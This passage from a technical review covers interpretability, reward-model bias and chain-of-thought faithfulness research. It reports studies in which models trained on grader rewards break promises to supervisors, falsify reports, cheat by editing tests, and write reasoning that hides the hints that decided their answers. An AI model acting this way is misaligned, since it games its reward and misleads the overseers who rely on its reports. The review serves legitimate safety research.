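Readers of Lange and colleagues' work disagreed about whether the Boolean result matters. One cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and wanted to see inputs on which the lookup table and the network give different outputs. Such inputs are easy to find if they can include values other than 1 and −1. A simple lookup table can recognize each yes case with a unit such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). For a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1 and d = 1, the original network computes e = 2 and outputs 1, while all four units of the lookup table output 0.

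The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but didn't accept it as a definition. They described two models that multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The two would give the same output for every input, but an explanation of how the first works would be false of the second. Another reader asked what was wrong with a one-layer account if it reproduced the network perfectly. The researchers replied that people use transcoders to learn how the model solves a task, and that a perfect reconstruction might not show them this.

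The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new input. If a single-layer transcoder matched its layer on every possible activation, it would also correctly predict the effect of any edit before the layer, because such an edit only changes the activation the layer receives. The two mechanisms could differ only in how they respond to changes inside the layer. A cross-layer transcoder spans many layers, so many more edits fall inside it. Setting e, f, g and h to zero is one such edit, and the lookup table predicts its result incorrectly, even though it is correct on all 16 inputs.

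The difference between two mechanisms can matter even if they agree on every input. An engineer who plans to change an intermediate step in multiplication would alter the carried digits in the school method, but the running total in repeated addition. The difference also matters to anyone asking whether a model calculates its answers or looks them up.

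## Reward models: what accompanies a high score and what raises it

A transcoder stands in for one layer of a network. A reward model stands in for people's judgments, and developers train other models to score well on it. An explanation that mentions a reward model may therefore be an answer to any of three questions:

- What raises the reward model's score?
- What did people prefer when they compared responses?
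- What does a model trained on the score come to pursue?

The features that accompany a high score can differ from those that raise it. Suppose that people always chose the more accurate of two answers, and that accurate answers tended to be longer. A reward model trained on these choices might respond to accuracy, length or both, and in each case its scores would be correlated with length. A language model trained on those scores might write longer answers even if length alone had no effect on the scores, because adding correct details also adds words. Someone could describe any of these facts as "length bias".

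### The average difference and the treatment effect

The simplest way to measure how a reward model responds to an attribute W, such as positive sentiment, is to compare average scores:

naive difference = E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

Here R is the score, E is an average, and W is 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the rest. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, point out that people often read this number as a treatment effect, which is a different quantity:

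treatment effect = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the same response that differ only in W. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the naive difference includes the reward model's penalty for typos.

Only one version of each response exists, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other. GPT-4o also made changes that nobody had requested, such as correcting typos, even when the instructions told it to change nothing else. Suppose that a positive response with typos scores 1.0, and that the rewriter produces these versions:

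| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive | yes | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | negative | no | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | positive | no | 1.5 |

Single rewriting compares the original with the rewrite and gives 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so positive sentiment seems to lower the score by half a point. Double rewriting compares the two rewritten versions and gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Sentiment has no effect in this example, and the half point came from the typos. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) averages the double-rewriting difference over many responses.

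If the original had been negative, the same typo correction would have made positive sentiment seem to raise the score by half a point. These errors cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative responses and the same number of typos in each group. Single rewriting therefore gives a wrong estimate mainly when typos are more common in one group, which is also when the naive difference is wrong.

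Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It is as likely to fix typos when making a response positive as when making it negative.
2. The effect of those changes on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute.

The rewriter doesn't have to make the same mistakes every time, because random ones cancel over many responses.

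### How the estimates behaved in tests

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked whether beginning with a vowel affects the score of the reward model FsfairX, which it presumably doesn't. One of these reviews, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. Its rewrite scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite of the rewrite. The single-rewrite method compares the original with its rewrite and estimates the vowel's effect at −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and estimates it at 0. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

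Another test treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. As the mix of about 9,000 reviews shifted until every positive review was long and every negative one short, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate didn't move. A further test measured the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM as the helpful responses became increasingly complex. The naive estimate rose, but both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, so this test shows that the rewriting estimates are stable, but not that they are the right size.

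For several leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT built one of these models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. RATE's estimates showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive comparison did, and they indicated that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

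### When double rewriting fails

Double rewriting gives a wrong answer if the rewriter's errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds friendly details when it makes a response positive but not when it makes one negative, and these details raise the score by 0.3 points. RATE will then estimate that positive sentiment raises the score by 0.3 points even if sentiment has no effect, because the positive version in every comparison has the extra details.

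Length is a difficult case for this reason. Making an answer longer always changes something else, because the rewriter has to add information, examples or filler. If it adds filler, and the reward model penalizes filler, RATE may show little effect of length even though longer answers with more substance would score higher. The finding that length bias is largely an artifact therefore applies to the kind of lengthening that GPT-4o does.

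The assumption that effects add can also fail. RATE compares two rewritten versions of a response, which are usually tidier than the original. If sentiment affected the score only in tidy text, RATE would overstate its effect on the untidy originals. Sometimes the rewritten versions hardly resemble the original. One response in a test set asked the user to explain the term "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o instead explained that Task Rabbit is a service for hiring help, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A negative rewrite of that version kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the two rewrites avoids attributing the benefit of answering the question to sentiment, but it measures the effect of sentiment on a different reply from the original.

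Even a perfect estimate of an attribute's effect on a reward model's score describes only the score. Reber and colleagues note that it isn't clear how the reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained on its scores.

### Dividing a score among parts of the network

Researchers can also look for the causes of a score inside the reward model. Nadaf used the reward-lens library to check whether a component's share of the score predicts the effect of activation patching. The test covered two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 64 components (one attention component and one MLP in each of 32 layers). The last MLP had one of the ten largest shares for at least 192 of 200 response pairs in each of three categories.

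Nadaf then took one pair from each category, swapped each component's activations between the preferred and the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. If shares predicted these effects perfectly, the rank correlation between shares and effects would be 1.

| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
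| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but swapping them had almost no effect. Swapping the first two MLPs moved the score by 30.3 and 11.5 points.

Nadaf argues that other paths through the network compensate for a missing late MLP. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it to compensate. That MLP may add about the same amount to the scores of both responses, so swapping its activations changes nothing. The large effects of the early MLPs are also hard to interpret. A change of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in this category. Early layers carry information about individual words, so moving their activations from one text into another may just disrupt the network. The results for these three pairs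 suggest that shares are a poor substitute for patching in both models, but they don't show which components produce the preference.

Nadaf also steered Skywork along directions associated with traits. The score rose by about 1.0 point per unit of the "agreement" direction and by 0.9 per unit of "verbosity". But Skywork gave lower scores to text that was more sycophantic or longer. As with Qwen's disclaimer feature, the effect of steering didn't match the direction's name, although the text comparisons used only two or three pairs per trait.

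### Features that detect finished solutions

Rewards can also mislead researchers who use them to choose data for an SAE. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning run. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them, hoping to find features of good reasoning.

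They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 over all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they mapped the solutions using only the features that best distinguished the groups. Much of that increase comes from the selection, because they chose the features and measured the separation on the same solutions.

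Nagilla and colleagues next checked what besides reasoning distinguished the high-reward solutions from the low-reward ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. A classifier that used the words of the text reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. The team concludes that the features mostly distinguish complete solutions from incomplete ones.

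Completeness may well be a cause of the reward, because a grader that checks final answers can't give credit for a missing one. Labeling the features "good reasoning" would be a mistake. The features also don't explain any reward model's score, since they come from a language model's activations and nobody changed them to see what would happen. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to train another SAE on unfiltered solutions to find out whether selecting solutions by reward caused the difference.

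### Length bias

Concern about length bias grew out of experiments on both reward models and the language models trained with them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Llama-7B on three datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). Other language models then compared the trained models' outputs with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

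| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of score gain among outputs of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the third row, Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the score improved within each group. On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement came with longer outputs. Few outputs could be compared directly because lengths before and after training overlapped little. In a more constrained training run with greater overlap, the share of improvement within groups was still only 15 percent. The gains accompanied length, but the longer outputs may also have contained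 more information, and the reward model may have responded to that.

The last row comes from an intervention on the training itself. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to outputs of a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Rewarding length was enough to match the usual win rates. This doesn't show that the usual training worked the same way, or that more words are enough on their own. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight outputs from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 percent. The model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56 percent of comparisons, so the training must have changed something else. The judges may also have had a length bias, so the win rates are uncertain evidence of what people would prefer.

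Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation by balancing the training data so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13 but reduced the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The original reward model had apparently learned little beyond length and features correlated with it. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

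These results are compatible with RATE's smaller estimates for length. Reber and colleagues tested newer reward models and measured how the score changes when GPT-4o rewrites a text. Singhal and colleagues mostly studied how a language model changes during training, when it can adopt any feature that accompanies a high score.

### Training reward models to ignore correlates

Balancing the data requires developers to know which correlate to balance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid this with a method called Crome. A language model lists attributes that ought to matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. The loss for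 a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when d is 0, so the reward model pays a price for favoring an irrelevant answer because it is long or well formatted.

The ties also help with the problem that RATE addresses. Each pair with a changed attribute consists of an original and a single rewrite, so the two responses differ in the rewriter's habits as well as in the attribute. Reusing the same pair with an unrelated question, and labeling it a tie, discourages the reward model from basing its scores on those habits.

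With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome chose the preferred response in 87.8 percent of comparisons on the benchmark RewardBench. An earlier augmentation method called RRM reached 82.5 percent, and ordinary training reached 81.2 percent. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7 to 87.1 percent, and reasoning, where it rose from 87.3 to 94.4 percent. These results come from a reward model that compares two responses directly. In a version that scores each response separately, Crome was less accurate than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8 against 69.2 percent).

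RewardBench measures a reward model's agreement with stated preferences, not what raises its score. reWordBench is a more relevant test because it paraphrases the text or adds irrelevant material without changing which response is better. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of change. But Srivastava and colleagues call their chosen attributes "causal", which assumes that people's true preferences depend only on such attributes. The experiments test whether a reward model can learn to score responses by the chosen attributes, but they don't test that assumption.

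In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model's structure instead. Their method, CausalRM, splits the final activation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and calculates the score from the causal part alone. During training, a second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the network learns to make those predictions fail. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to rebuild the original activation.

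On conversations, accuracy rose from 70.6 percent for a standard reward model to 72.3 percent, and on data from other sources it rose from 59.7 to 62.3 percent. Language models trained on the scores solved 74.0 percent of mathematics problems like those in the training data, compared with 67.8 percent after training on a standard reward model and 72.5 percent for the best alternative.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 percent of the preferred responses in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

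This is good evidence that CausalRM resists one artificial correlate, but the design doesn't guarantee that the causal part contains only causes. Training pushes whatever predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. A correlate such as length also predicts preferences, so it could end up in the causal part, and the preference labels alone couldn't reveal the error. A separate limit on how much information the causal part holds may help by excluding weak cues. Yang and colleagues also report that average scores barely varied across groups of responses sorted by length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But they grouped existing responses and didn't edit any, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of changing a response's length.

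### Inferring a goal from behavior

Even a reward model that responds to the right features doesn't determine what a language model learns from its scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to reconstruct the scores from a trained model's behavior. They trained a scoring network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also included responses from the same model before reinforcement learning. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. New models trained on the reconstructed scores won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the original trained model, so their outputs were nearly as good.

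This is high predictive fidelity, but it reveals little about goals. The reconstruction rests on the formula

R(x, y) = log [π_E(y | x) / π_0(y | x)] + c(x)

where π_E and π_0 are the probabilities that the model gives response y to prompt x after and before training, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. The formula assigns a reward function to any two models, whatever made them differ. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can lead to the same behavior, and say that they only need one that explains the change.

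They also trained an SAE on the scoring network, flagged features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known bad responses, and retrained the language model with a penalty on those features. In one setting, the gap between the score used in training and a ground-truth score fell from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. The flagged features are therefore useful for correcting behavior, but the improvement doesn't prove that the original training had rewarded them, because penalizing a correlate of padding can also reduce padding.

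### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to score well with the grader and a model that tries to do what its users and developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what those people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model by changing what a model believes. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

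Changing only the belief about the grader isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may want to please the grader or may have inferred that users like the style too. A similar inference spoiled an early experiment. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a particular style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. They therefore give a model opposing beliefs about two parties:

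| What the model believes | A model that serves its developer | A model that pleases the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Both want honesty | is honest | is honest |
| Grader wants the task finished, developer wants honesty | is honest | finishes the task |
| Grader wants honesty, developer wants the task finished | finishes the task | is honest |

To instill these beliefs, they fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI model behaves, so the model can't simply copy behavior from them. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

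gap = rate of the behavior when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the preferences are reversed

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognized such prompts as tests and answered accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please different parties: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. Whatever the reason, changes in the gap seem more trustworthy than its absolute size.

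They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models' choice of coding style increasingly followed the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. This counts against the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better.

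In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded task completion as it had before seeing any documents, so those documents didn't make it less honest. The change came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

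The method also gave a plausible result on models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

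The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the fine-tuned copies may differ from the originals in more than their beliefs. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Either motive would produce the same response to these documents, so distinguishing them would require documents in which pleasing the grader no longer protects the model from modification.

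## Chain of thought: reasons that predict an answer and reasons that produce it

Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune models on thousands of invented documents to find out whom the models were trying to please. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers seems a much easier way to learn its reasons. Readers who do this usually assume both that the text states the considerations that decided the answer and that writing it helped produce the answer, but either assumption can be true without the other.

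| Case | Text names what decided the answer | Writing the text helped produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A model works through a calculation that is too long to do in one step | Yes | Yes |
| A model settles on an answer, then accurately describes why | Yes | No |
| A model has to reason its way to a diagnosis, and an unmentioned fact about the patient tilts the reasoning | No | Yes |
| A model takes its answer from a hint, then invents an argument for it | No | No |

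Experimenters test whether a model's stated reasons determined its answer by editing the prompt. If the stated reason for a diagnosis is the patient's age, they change the age and rerun the model. They test whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer by keeping the prompt fixed, editing, shortening or replacing the reasoning, and then letting the model answer. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but they add that a causal chain can still omit important parts of the computation.

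### Hints that change answers without appearing in the reasoning

The best-known early evidence that a chain of thought can misidentify the cause of an answer comes from Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often picked B on the next question even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

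A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets this experiment as a test of whether the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. On this reading, the experiment refutes that model because the bias changed the answer while the reasoning stayed roughly constant. But the reasoning did change, because the models argued for different answers. The bias may have changed the answer by changing the argument. The experiment shows that the written reasoning omitted a deciding consideration, but it doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

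In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put an explicit answer into the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that models trained to reason mention cues much more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues give their figures as 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The rates depend heavily on the details of the test, but in every study a substantial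 share of the reasoning texts left out the hint.

Researchers learned more in some cases by also looking inside the model. In one, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. Their analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce 4. Someone reading the derivation would mistake the 0.8 for a cause of the answer.

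The same researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a case with no hint. The model's explanation described carrying the one, but inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce it. The example is evidence that a model can misreport its method, but it provides little evidence about whether a model uses the steps it writes before answering.

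In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint is different from giving a false account. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time when it changed the answer. They then sampled 128 chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had about a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains that ended in the hinted answer. They take this as a sign that a single chain is often just incomplete.

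That figure is possible even if individual chains rarely mention the hint. If each chain had a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 0.9 (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who read only one chain would miss the hint 87 percent of the time. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in marks beside the options.

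### Whether the written steps do any work

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether reasoning that omitted a hint had still affected the answer. They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and let the model answer again. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one setting. In another test, they trained a model to forget a single step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the eligible chains contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

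Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains that fail the hint test are faithful by other standards. A simpler reading is that the tests measure different things. Replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the text contributed to the answer, and text can contribute without mentioning the hint. In the forgetting test, the model answers without writing any reasoning, so the result shows that the model relies on the knowledge behind a step, but not that writing the step helped. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of an unmentioned hint's influence can pass through the reasoning text. This supports the suspicion that the pattern used by Turpin and colleagues affected the model's answers partly by changing its written argument.

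Removing the entire text can't show which steps matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests one step at a time by slightly changing the numbers in it and making the model answer early. The paper calls the step "true-thinking" if the answer changes and "decorative" if the change has almost no effect. In an example that Barez and colleagues describe from Lanham and colleagues' 2023 work, a model asked for the square root of 144 still answered 12 after the experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have recalled the answer from memory, in which case the step was decorative.

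Errors in a chain of thought can also show that the model did work it didn't write down. A model may write that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 two lines later without comment. A reader who followed the written steps exactly would get a different answer from the model's. Arcuschin and colleagues documented corrections of this kind.

Removing a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even if the content of the reasoning didn't matter, because each extra token gives the network another round of computation. Pfau and colleagues found that some models could solve problems they otherwise failed if they first produced meaningless filler, such as dots. To show that a model uses what it wrote, an experimenter has to change the content while keeping the length about the same.

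### When editing a step changes the mechanism

Another problem with changing the content is that a model may notice and work differently as a result. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains of thought in the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the chain includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, as it should if it used the edited number, or with the original 541.

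The model followed the edit 39.3 percent of the time on average across five such steps. Even where it only had to copy the finished sum, it followed the edit about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the written reasoning. That inference seems too strong, because the edit leaves the earlier, correct numbers in place. A model could ignore the edited number and still use the written reasoning to reach the original result.

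Next, they let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73 percent, the model openly corrected the error, and in 3 percent it carried the error through to the final answer. In the other 23 percent, it reached the correct answer either by adding an unnecessary step that made the error harmless or by ignoring what it had written. When a language model labeled all 3,072 continuations, the share of open corrections was lower (67 percent) and the share of errors carried through was higher (12 percent).

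The model was evidently good at detecting errors, so Kang and colleagues tested whether detecting an error changed how it used the text. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, for 20 other sums, with and without edits. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed an edited step.

| Attention while processing the edited step | Model followed the edit |
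|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

The second row is a control showing that imposing an attention pattern from another sum doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. The model mostly relied on the step when its attention was held to the pattern it uses on ordinary text. When its attention was free to adjust, it shifted away from the number that looked wrong. An experimenter who only edited the text would have concluded that the step hardly mattered.

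This resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found when they ablated layers, but here a single wrong digit triggered it. The result comes from one step of one easy task, though a few other steps showed the same pattern more weakly. Forcing ordinary attention onto an edited text also creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Still, the difference between 21 and 73 percent is a good reason to treat a failed text edit as inconclusive, because the model may normally depend on a step but stop depending on it once the step is edited.

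### How much explanations help an observer predict

Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become less useful because planted cues sway newer models less often. They instead start from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanation delivers. If an observer correctly predicts 80 percent of a model's answers without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation has removed a net 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

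The questions came from seven public datasets, including medical records and census data. A model might be given the record of a man in his forties with a certain type of chest pain, predict whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. The related question described another real patient whose record differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and five language models as observers. For the 18 models under study, explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, corresponding to gains of 11 to 37 percent. The conclusion held when the observers were given the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

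The averages combine subjects with very different gains, such as 43 percent on diabetes and only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall from perfect prediction is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't always be predicted. But most of the shortfall for Qwen3-32B has some other cause, since an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78 percent, compared with the 36 percent that its explanations provided.

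An explanation might help predict a model's behavior simply because it adds sensible information about the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
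| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than other models' explanations, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. Access to a reasoning trace can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce one and still had it. But in the table, explanations from other models delivered about 90 percent of the gain, even though those models had no access to the computation they were explaining. They may have described it correctly anyway, since models trained on similar text probably weigh similar considerations. The small difference between the columns is much better evidence of self-knowledge than the overall gain.

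Some explanations also misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if every observer who read it predicted the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. One example is GPT-5.2's explanation in the moral dilemma where swapping the victims' genders reversed its choice. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Repeating both versions many times would show how much of the difference is due to gender.

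Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. Concealed bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer task, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues caution that models with an incentive to hide their reasoning might behave differently.

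### How a rationale that names a correlate can score well

It is reasonable to expect a faithful explanation to help an observer predict a model's answers, unless the observer could already predict them. But an explanation can also help without being faithful, and its score depends on which related questions the experimenter chooses.

The earlier model answers yes whenever cue C is present and ignores cue S, but its rationale cites S. If 20 of 100 related questions differ from the original question in whether C is present, the model's answer changes in those 20. An observer who hasn't seen the rationale assumes the answer never changes and is right 80 times, while an observer who has seen it predicts a change whenever S changes.

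In the first set of questions, the cues usually change together. S changes in 17 of the 20 questions where C changes, and in 3 of the other 80. In the second set they change independently, so S changes in 4 of the 20 questions where C changes and in 16 of the other 80.

| Related questions | Right without rationale | Right with rationale citing S | Gain | Gain if the rationale cited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
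| S and C nearly always change together | 80 | 94 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| S and C change independently | 80 | 68 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The same rationale looks excellent in one set and harmful in the other, even though S has no effect on the model in either. A score of 0.70 would be almost twice the highest average that Mayne and colleagues measured for any model.

The comparisons use real records, and the model reads only the description, so comparing two patients who differ in a single feature is equivalent to editing that feature in the prompt. If that feature is S, the answer stays the same and the rationale fails. Correlated features are less likely to confound pairs that differ in at most two features than pairs chosen at random, but S and C can still change together when a pair differs in two.

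Mayne and colleagues didn't edit one feature at a time because such edits can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact, and because artificial edits can describe impossible patients. When they applied an earlier method to the breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent records. A good compromise might be to keep the real records but report the gain separately for pairs that differ in only one feature. If a high score disappeared for those pairs, the explanations would probably be identifying correlates rather than causes.

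Features inside the network can also match across two runs without causing the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered directly with its activations when it reasoned first. They passed both through the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) and measured how much the active features overlapped. A large overlap might suggest that the reasoning reflects what causes the direct answer. To test this, they ablated the shared features in the direct run and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

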